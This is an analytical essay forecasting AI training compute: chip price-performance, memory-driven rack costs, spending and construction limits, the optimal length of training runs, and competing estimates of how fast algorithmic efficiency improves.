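For data centres, the more important comparison is between GPU generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that a rack of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs costs about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a rack of 72 GB300s. Epoch AI had estimated that each Rubin GPU has 2.2 times the GB300's inference capacity, so capacity per dollar improves by only 13%. If the Rubin rack costs $9.1 million, as Bernstein estimates in Exame's *Novo sistema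 de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026), capacity per dollar falls by about 3%. Rubin might do better on training speed.

Memory explains less than half of the increase. By Morgan Stanley's figures, a Rubin rack contains about $2 million of memory, up 435%, so memory adds about $1.6 million of the extra $3.8 million. Some of that pays for more memory, and more complex networking, cooling and power equipment also raise the cost. If memory later became five times cheaper, the rack would cost $6.2 million on Morgan Stanley's figures and about $6.5 million on Bernstein's. That would recover between 0.3 and 0.5 doublings, which in the running example equals eight months to a year if only price-performance grows, or five to seven weeks if all three factors grow.

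Prices may rise further first. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had warned large customers of price increases on servers shipping from early 2027, in many cases of more than 15%. Financial Express' *Nvidia AI servers may get 15% costlier* noted that Nvidia had not confirmed this. In November, Shilov reported that Nvidia had revised its pricing for the financial year starting in early 2027 because of rising costs, which is consistent with the earlier report but doesn't confirm the amount. A 15% increase would undo 0.2 doublings of price-performance, or about five months of progress at the running example's rate.

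TrendForce expects memory to remain scarce through 2027, and Nvidia's chief executive has said the shortage could last a few years. But price rises are slowing, manufacturers are adding capacity, and designers can use less memory per chip. Nvidia is reportedly considering 8 layers of memory instead of 12 in each stack on its Rubin Ultra chip. The same supply of memory could then equip 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory.

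### Reasons the trend could hold

The high margins that make chips expensive also leave room for price cuts. Large buyers can design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do, or buy from AMD. A credible alternative could also force Nvidia to lower its prices even if few customers switched. The shortage weakens this pressure in the near term because all of these chips need HBM from the same three suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. Competition would produce only a one-time gain in price-performance.

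New designs could raise the limits. Ho and colleagues assume a chip loses the energy stored in its transistors and wires as heat every time they switch. Adiabatic, or reversible, circuits could recover some of that energy. The limit also excludes optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. Ho and colleagues think training runs beyond 10³⁵ physical FLOP would probably need such radical changes. None of these technologies has an established price trend, so they widen the range of possible outcomes more than they support any particular growth rate.

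The industry has also escaped predicted limits before. In the early 2000s, its roadmap projected that leakage, the current that escapes through transistors even when they are idle, would dominate chips' power use by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then introduced a new transistor shape with far less leakage, and one 2014 study put leakage at under 2% of a processor's energy use. In 2017, Grace tentatively found that hardware progress had slowed to a tenfold gain every twelve years, but that rate did not describe the following years well.

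But some predictions that a trend would end were correct. Processor clock speeds have barely risen for many years, and designers had to add cores to keep increasing performance. The history therefore gives us reason to be confident that engineers will find other ways to improve chips, but not that the new ways will improve them as cheaply or as quickly as the old ones did.

### Extrapolating by time or by production

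Extending the price trend over time assumes that costs fall at a steady yearly rate. Researchers call this pattern Moore's law, even for products other than chips. Under Wright's law, the cost per unit instead falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production (all the units ever made).

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law did best, but only slightly better than Moore's. The two laws make the same prediction when production grows exponentially, as it usually had.

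Moore's law and Wright's law would diverge if chip production stopped growing. Suppose production has grown 2.5-fold a year while price-performance has grown 1.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative production then corresponds to 0.37 doublings of price-performance. If annual production levels off, Moore's law still predicts a 29-fold improvement over the next ten years, but Wright's law predicts only a doubling, because cumulative production grows just sevenfold. Under Wright's law, the yearly gain falls from 19% in the first year to 3% in the tenth.

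In the running example, if spending stops growing after three years but price-performance keeps growing 1.4-fold, the wait is 7.7 years. If chip production levels off at the same time and Wright's law holds, the wait becomes 8.7 years. Both figures depend on assumed inputs, but the difference shows why a forecaster should be careful about assuming that one kind of growth stops while the others continue unchanged.

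The historical data can't show which law is right, because production and time increased together. Lower prices also increase demand, so falling costs cause some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues mention studies that found large improvements with little growth in production, which counts against a strict version of Wright's law. A sensible forecast would put some weight on both laws.

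Both kinds of forecast become less reliable as they look further ahead. With data from 1977 to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast the price of solar electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five. For Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues show that the expected squared error is proportional to:

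**τ + (τ²/m) × f²/(p² + v)**

Here τ and m are again the years ahead and the number of past yearly changes. p and f are the average past and future growth of cumulative production, in logarithms, and v is how much the past growth varied from year to year. If production keeps growing steadily at its old rate, the final fraction is 1 and the formula matches the one for Moore's law. If v is zero and growth halves, the second term shrinks to a quarter, because the forecast covers less new experience. In that case, the typical error of a 20-year forecast based on ten past changes falls by about 30%. However, the formula assumes that the forecaster knows future production, which nobody does.

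The memory shortage is a good test of such formulas. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM costs fell about 36% a year, and yearly changes typically differed from that trend by a factor of about 1.5. A tripling of prices in one year would be about four standard deviations from the trend, which is extremely unlikely under a normal distribution. In their model, prices would then resume falling from the higher level. Nagy and colleagues instead assume that costs return to the old trend line. For a shortage caused by limited factory capacity, at least a partial return seems more likely, but it may come too late to affect an AI forecast that ends in six years.

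### What the tournament forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) and 89 experts. It asked them to forecast the lowest price of a given amount of computing speed on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Only about 30 of the superforecasters answered this question.

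Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the XPT forecasters' median for 2024 as 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, converted into lifetime computation. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that prices halve every 4.1 years, so price-performance grows 18% a year. At that rate, the running example would take 82 years with price-performance alone, or 6.3 years with all three factors.

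The forecasters who expected slow progress pointed to physical limits, the slower price declines since 2010, and the risk of a war over Taiwan. Others expected a return to faster historical trends, or new technologies such as optical computing. Cotra expected prices to halve every 2.5 years, partly because she counted gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision. The tournament question excluded those gains.

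By 2023, Epoch's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval for the end of 2024. Some participants had used outdated prices, so they unknowingly predicted that hardware would become more expensive. The question also specified retail prices, although large companies may pay only a half or a third as much.

This error makes the 4.1-year figure difficult to use. If the true level in 2024 was five times the median forecast, prices would need to halve only every 6.5 years to reach the superforecasters' 2050 level. But if the forecasters had known the correct starting level, they would probably have raised their 2050 forecast too. Their answers are better evidence that informed people expected a slowdown than of how large it would be.

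### Three scenarios

The table applies three growth rates to the running example, and the last column also includes the usual growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. The waits are calculated from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Those for price-performance alone do not account for the energy limit.

| Scenario | Yearly growth in price-performance | Wait from price-performance alone (years) | Wait with all three factors (years) |
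|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 1.4-fold | 41 | 5.9 |
| Slowdown | 1.1-fold | 145 | 6.5 |
| Flat | None | Never | 6.9 |

Epoch's purchase series can help tell these scenarios apart. It stood at 2.33 times the H100 baseline at the end of 2025. If the trend holds, it should reach about 4.6 times the baseline at the end of 2027 and 8.9 times at the end of 2029. Two new chip generations that each raised performance much more than price would be evidence that the trend is continuing, especially if the gains did not come from shorter number formats or a cut in margins.

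In the slowdown scenario, the figure would be 2.8 at the end of 2027 and 3.4 at the end of 2029. Evidence for this scenario would be new chips that are clearly faster but cost almost proportionately more, even after memory prices have eased. The early rack estimates for Vera Rubin fit this scenario better than a continued trend, but they cover only one generation, and analysts priced it during a shortage.

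If price-performance is flat, the figure stays near 2.3. By 2027, this would be hard to distinguish from the slowdown scenario, because one change in the mix of chips could hide the difference. Two successive generations with no gain in performance per dollar would be stronger evidence of a stall if memory was plentiful and sellers' margins were stable or falling. If margins rose during a flat period, chips would still be getting cheaper to make, and competition could later lower prices.

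## Spending, construction and the length of training runs

All three price-performance scenarios assume that spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. In the running example, slowing price-performance growth from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold a year removes 0.35 doublings a year and adds eight months to the wait. Slowing spending growth from 2.5-fold to 1.03-fold a year, roughly the growth rate of the world economy, would remove 1.28 doublings a year and add more than three and a half years. A forecast that slows only price-performance may therefore leave out the larger slowdown.

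### Where the growth in compute came from

Training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), mainly because developers used larger computers. Heffernan, citing Epoch AI, reports that the number of chips used for frontier models has grown 1.7-fold a year since 2018, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Measured in doublings, longer runs account for 32% of this growth and faster chips for 26%.

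Faster chips also cost more, so this breakdown doesn't separate spending from price-performance, but purchase costs do. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their cost doubled every 13 months. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.33-fold a year. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

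| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 1.9-fold | 0.92 |
| Price-performance | 1.33-fold | 0.41 |
| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 0.49 |
| All three | 3.5-fold | 1.82 |

The total falls short of the four- to fivefold growth in training compute by 0.2 to 0.5 doublings a year. Shorter number formats may explain part of the difference, since the supercomputer figures use 16-bit performance. The estimates also cover different years and models. Price-performance still accounts for less than a quarter of the growth in the table.

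In the running example, spending means the cost of a whole training run, so it already includes the effect of longer runs. If hardware spending grew 1.9-fold a year and run length grew 1.4-fold, that cost would grow about 2.7-fold a year, close to the assumed 2.5. Multiplying the 2.5 by another 1.4 for run length would count longer runs twice.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer with a deadline can start training now or wait for better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* works out the best compromise. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T delivers effective compute proportional to:

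**e^(gS) × (T − S)**

For a training run that ends on a fixed date, effective compute is largest when the run lasts 1/g years, where g is the continuous annual rate at which hardware and algorithms together improve. Counting only hardware, at the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2022, the best length was about three and a half years. With hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is ln(1.35) + ln(3), or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening at their recent rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

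Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead assumes a one-year limit, which gives a central date of March 2029. Developers could train for longer if they expected slow progress in chips and algorithms. But if price-performance growth fell to 1.1-fold a year and nothing else changed, the optimal training run would lengthen only from 8.6 to 10.1 months. This would give a one-time gain of 0.23 compute doublings, saving about a month in the running example.

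Real developers don't plan this carefully. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* found that they often used outdated hardware, and researchers associated with EleutherAI said they rarely thought about delaying a run to get better chips. The lengths of past runs were still consistent with all but the shortest of Epoch's proposed limits. In a comment on the critique, an Epoch staff member defended the argument as an upper bound and noted that recent large runs often took up to 90 days. The exact optimum is doubtful, but there is still a practical reason for a limit, because a model that spends two years in training risks being out of date on release.

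If training runs in the running example keep getting longer for two years and then stop lengthening, while hardware spending, price-performance and algorithms continue as before, the wait rises from 5.9 years to 6.5. The hardware slowdown causes almost exactly the same delay.

Developers could compensate for slower price-performance gains by adding chips faster, for example by spreading one training run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for frontier training was already growing about 2.4-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold for the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Training hardware can grow faster than the total stock only by taking a larger share of it.

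### New capacity and who gets it

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and might reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth was for total capacity since 2022, so it included the 2023 surge.

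The installed total grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, close to the growth in new sales. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, though new sales added only 3.3 times as much of it as a year earlier, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Its growth still has further to slow, because an installed total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it.

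Dividing the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new capacity by the 1.49-fold growth in purchase price-performance leaves 1.68-fold growth in spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, is growing roughly 70% a year, which agrees well with this figure. Price-performance therefore accounts for about 43% of the growth in world capacity, a much larger share than it does of the growth in training compute. If price-performance growth slowed to 1.1-fold a year while spending kept growing at the same rate, new capacity would grow 1.85-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

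The leading developers are increasing their compute spending faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, as of November 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These figures include spending on experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how fast spending on a single training run is growing.

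Developers can grow this fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world's stock instead grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they would need all of the world's AI compute in under four years.

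Once their share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even if price-performance kept improving at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year. Total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Three years of 2.7-fold growth would raise that share from 1% to 19%.

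### Longer waits for larger projects

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argue that growth will slow before money runs out, because larger projects take longer to build. They expect investors to scale up in steps of about tenfold, waiting each time to see what the new system earns. If each step takes longer to build, investors also wait longer for the evidence they need to fund the next one.

| Project | Investment in compute | Estimated wait (years) |
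|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

By these estimates, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Edelman and Ho started with OpenAI's compute stock, which they valued at over $15 billion and thought was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer waits would delay it until about 2035 and reduce average growth over the decade to roughly 1.5-fold a year.

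Edelman and Ho were much more certain of the effect's direction than of its size. Builders can start applying for permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors might also learn enough from benchmarks to fund the next step before the last one earns anything. The argument applies to a developer's total compute, so Edelman and Ho thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that total.

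Developers' spending hasn't slowed so far. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold trend that Edelman and Ho expected to weaken. According to their table, Anthropic's move from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to tens of billions should have involved waits of two years or more. Anthropic avoided some of this waiting by agreeing in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Renting finished data centres lets one developer grow quickly without adding to the world's supply.

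Individual construction projects are a better test. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and May 2026. In its data, Colossus 2 grows from no capacity in February 2025 to the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s by July 2026. Edelman and Ho had expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now projects that it will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Both cases suggest that the waits are shorter than the table implies, at least for projects costing tens of billions of dollars.

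But Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Between Colossus 2 and Hyperion, the size of the largest site would grow 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold before. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) cites a count by the property firm CBRE in which capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts during 2025. That count may miss AI campuses in new locations. The evidence so far fits a milder version of the lead-time argument, but nobody has yet tested it at the scale where developers would need new chip factories.

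### When funding stops growing

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that compute growth will slow when developers can no longer pay for the next training system. He estimates that a leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and that its 2026 successor, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers a $140 billion system barely plausible and thinks a $770 billion one couldn't happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, compute growth would fall from 3.55-fold a year to the 1.4-fold that price-performance provides.

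He expected Abilene to have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, close to Epoch AI's projection of 1 million by November of that year. His 2028 system now looks harder to build on time. It would have the power of 15 million H100s, four times what Epoch expects at the largest site at the start of 2028. A developer could link several sites or expand one quickly, but construction may slow growth before funding does.

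Funding has been more plentiful than a sceptic in 2025 might have expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Lenders have also bet on future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to an Anthropic expansion that the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed much of that debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion without its guarantee, at 8.5% interest.

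A $140 billion system in 2028 therefore seems affordable, but the $770 billion system seems much harder to afford. If the two companies' combined revenue doubled every year, it would reach $840 billion by August 2029, barely more than the cost of that system. If it tripled every year, it would reach $2.8 trillion. You and Bye calculate that continued tripling would make AI revenue as large as today's world economy in about six years, and they don't treat this as a reasonable forecast. Nesov's slowdown may come a few years later than he expected, but avoiding it altogether would require the economic transformation that he named as an exception.

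Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the cloud companies was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. They can borrow, but lenders would then have to supply a growing share of the money.

### How the 2024 limits have fared

Epoch's 2024 study of whether training could keep scaling until 2030 is now mainly of historical interest. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Reaching that size from Grok 4 would take 8.6 doublings, with training compute growing about threefold a year.

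The study projected that the largest campuses would draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, already had about 1.1 gigawatts in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Power has therefore limited individual sites less than the low end of that range implied. But AI as a whole now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

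The study identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the likely bottlenecks for chips. Epoch AI found that both did limit production in 2025, while the supply of the processors themselves did not. The problem continued into 2026 with a memory shortage.

The limit on data is harder to judge. Many large models are now sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more text. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model using 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets developers had disclosed contained around 40 trillion. Repeating text about five times does little harm, which nearly closes that gap. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times, and he doubts that so much repetition would work well. No run with a published compute estimate is large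 enough to test his calculation.

### When spending reaches its ceiling

Spending on a training run can outgrow the economy only while one of its shares is rising:

**spending on a run = world output × AI's share of output × the developer's share of AI spending × the run's share of the developer's spending**

None of the three shares can exceed 100%, and each will probably stop well below that. Once they stop rising, spending on the run grows at the rate of world output, which adds 0.04 doublings a year if output grows at an assumed 3%. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, physical compute grows 1.44-fold, and price-performance supplies 92% of that growth. Even ignoring the energy limit, growth in physical compute alone would take 38 years to close the running example's gap, or 111 years if price-performance grew 1.1-fold a year.

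AI's share of world output, a developer's share of AI compute and a single training run's share of the developer's spending can all still rise. AI spending is almost 1% of world output, and OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A run as expensive as Grok 4's would have used about 3% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. If AI's share tripled, the developer's share quadrupled and the run's share rose eightfold, spending on a run could increase 96-fold. Spending that grew 2.5-fold a year would reach that limit in about five years.

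The table shows the running example under different spending paths, with algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year throughout. The figures are calculated from assumed inputs and are not a forecast. The 1.5-fold row uses the average growth from Edelman and Ho's delayed trend, although they calculated it for a developer's whole stock of compute.

| Growth in spending | Years at 1.4-fold price-performance | Years at 1.1-fold | Extra wait (years) |
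|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year throughout | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 2.5-fold until the shares have risen 96-fold, then 1.03-fold | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.5-fold a year throughout | 7.5 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.03-fold a year throughout | 9.4 | 11.3 | 1.9 |

If spending starts at its ceiling, slower hardware causes almost three times as much delay as in the original example. Most of the remaining progress comes from algorithms, which by assumption keep improving threefold a year even though developers would have less new compute for research.

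If yearly spending on chips stopped rising, total computing capacity would still grow, because old chips keep working. Suppose yearly additions to capacity have grown 2.5-fold for a long time, and spending then goes flat while price-performance keeps improving 1.4-fold a year. If owners retire no chips, total capacity grows 1.84-fold in the next year and 1.64-fold in the year after, and its growth gradually slows toward 1.4-fold. If price-performance improves 1.1-fold a year instead, capacity grows 1.66-fold in the first year and 1.44-fold in the second. A developer could use this growing capacity for larger training runs for several years after spending stopped rising.

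AI could also raise the ceiling on spending by speeding up economic growth. If world output grew 10% a year instead of 3%, and spending grew with it, the wait at 1.4-fold price-performance would fall from 9.4 to 9.0 years. A larger effect would require AI's share of output to rise as well, which depends on whether investors expect the next system to earn back its cost.

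## How much faster algorithms would have to improve

Faster progress in algorithms can make up for slower progress in hardware. To keep the date the same, algorithms must add exactly as many doublings a year as hardware loses. In yearly growth factors, this means:

**required algorithmic rate = old algorithmic rate × old compute growth / new compute growth**

Compute growth here is growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. If only price-performance slows, spending growth cancels out.

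In the running example, if price-performance growth slows from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold a year, algorithms must improve 3.8-fold a year (3 × 1.4/1.1) instead of threefold. Efficiency then has to double every 6.2 months instead of every 7.6. If spending growth also falls from 2.5-fold to 1.03-fold a year, compute growth drops from 3.5-fold to 1.13-fold and algorithms must improve 9.3-fold a year. The table shows other cases, which are calculated from assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

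| What slows | Required algorithmic gain per year | Doubling time (months) | Extra doublings a year, relative to 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0-fold | 7.6 | None |
| Price-performance to 1.1-fold | 3.8-fold | 6.2 | 22% |
| Price-performance to zero growth | 4.2-fold | 5.8 | 31% |
| Spending to 1.5-fold | 5.0-fold | 5.2 | 46% |
| Spending to 1.03-fold | 7.3-fold | 4.2 | 81% |
| Price-performance to 1.1-fold and spending to 1.03-fold | 9.3-fold | 3.7 | 103% |

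Offsetting the hardware slowdown alone takes about a fifth more algorithmic progress each year. Offsetting both slowdowns takes twice as much.

The required rate does not depend on the size of the gap, but algorithms must sustain it for longer when the gap is larger. Over the example's 5.9 years, efficiency rises about 640-fold at the original rate, 2,600-fold at 3.8-fold a year, and 480,000-fold, or 18.9 doublings, at 9.3-fold a year. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, the median ceiling on all further algorithmic gains was about 17 doublings, so on that estimate algorithms could not sustain the 9.3-fold rate for the full 5.9 years.

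### If algorithms speed up late

A slowdown that begins partway doesn't change the target if algorithms speed up at the same moment. They need the same 3.8-fold rate, but for fewer years. If they speed up later, the remaining years must carry the whole loss:

**extra doublings a year = s × (Y − t) / (Y − u)**

s is again the number of doublings lost each year, and Y is the original wait. The slowdown begins in year t, and algorithms start improving faster in year u.

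Suppose price-performance in the running example slows at the start. To recover the lost doublings, algorithms must improve 4.0-fold a year from then on if they speed up after one year, 4.9-fold if they speed up after three years, and 15-fold if they speed up after five. The last rate is so high because less than a year is left. If spending also stops growing after three years, and algorithms speed up only then, they must improve 12-fold a year.

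A single large algorithmic gain could also offset the hardware slowdown. The slowdown removes 2.0 doublings over the 5.9 years, so one extra 4.1-fold improvement at any point in that period would be enough. Gains of that size have happened. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 46. But the assumed threefold rate already includes such advances at their usual frequency, so only one that would not otherwise have arrived in time would count towards the offset.

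### How researchers measure the rate

Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The disagreement also matters for whether AI research could come to accelerate itself without more compute. Tadepalli (2026) models this question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty.

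*Algorithmic progress in language models* is the usual source for a figure of about 3-fold, and its central estimate is 2.7-fold. Its researchers compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They then fitted a version of the scaling law that Epoch's Direct Approach uses, in which each parameter and each token of training data could count for more in later years. The growth in effective compute combines the growth in parameter efficiency and data efficiency.

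This method leaves out post-training and can't separate better algorithms from better data. Developers were also building larger models while they adopted new techniques, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports another objection, from the researcher Parker Whitfill. The model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and he argues that this could make the estimated growth rate too low or up to nine times too high.

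Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related capability C to training compute F:

**C = k × ln(F) + b**

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The remaining term, b, measures the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, b rose 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

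The result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations give about 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold because its k is lower, so compute accounts for less of the improvement and algorithms for more. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals range from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) measures the cost of running models, not of training them. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then estimates how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value when they were released, that cost fell 5.3-fold a year on a set of hard science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

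Some of that fall came from competition. To exclude its effect, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so prices should be close to costs. Those prices fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year, or 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold after dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware. The divisor assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, but the title of the Epoch AI page they cite refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave about 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold. The choice of models matters more. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-adjusted figures drop to 0.85-fold, which is a slight rise in cost, and 1.9-fold.

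The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most.

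The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year because a few models can determine each one. In an extreme example from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. A commenter on Scher's post suspected that wastefully trained models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B explained his result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. According to MIRI, he expects 20-fold a year overall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

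| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | Pre-training a model to predict text equally well |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Training a model to the same capability score |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | 3.2- to 3.3-fold | 1.4 to 7.9 | Running a model that gets the same benchmark score |
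| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | Training the smallest model that matches an old score |

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an old capability with less compute. He distinguished this from frontier progress, which he did not claim to measure. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help a developer reach a capability that no model has had before.

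Both appear in one dataset in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress that all developers shared raised effective compute 7.5-fold between the first part of that period and the last. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) annualises a gain of R over Δt years as log₂(R)/Δt. The midpoints of the first and last parts are about 1.6 years apart, so the shared gain comes to 1.8 doublings a year, or about 3.5-fold.

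Catch-up was much faster. Among major developers, the training compute of the smallest model that could score 15% fell 50-fold in just over two years, or about sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. The same data can therefore give either 3.5-fold or 60-fold, depending on the question.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. This may somewhat overstate compute's share across the whole industry. The best early model in their data, Llama 2 70B, was well behind the largest models of its time, so the growth in compute from that model to GPT-4.5 looks unusually steep.

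Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, accounts for part of the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. Measured as catch-up progress, this is a 33-fold gain, or five doublings. But DistilBERT's developers needed BERT to exist first, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation didn't reduce the compute needed to reach BERT's level of ability the first time.

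Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their main estimate for this reason. Scher objected that developers will use existing models to train new ones, so a catch-up estimate should include distilled models. He is right about catch-up, but a forecast of the first system to reach some capability can't assume that a better system exists to imitate. Distillation also can't explain everything. Scher notes that Ho and colleagues got similar results with distilled models included, and developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

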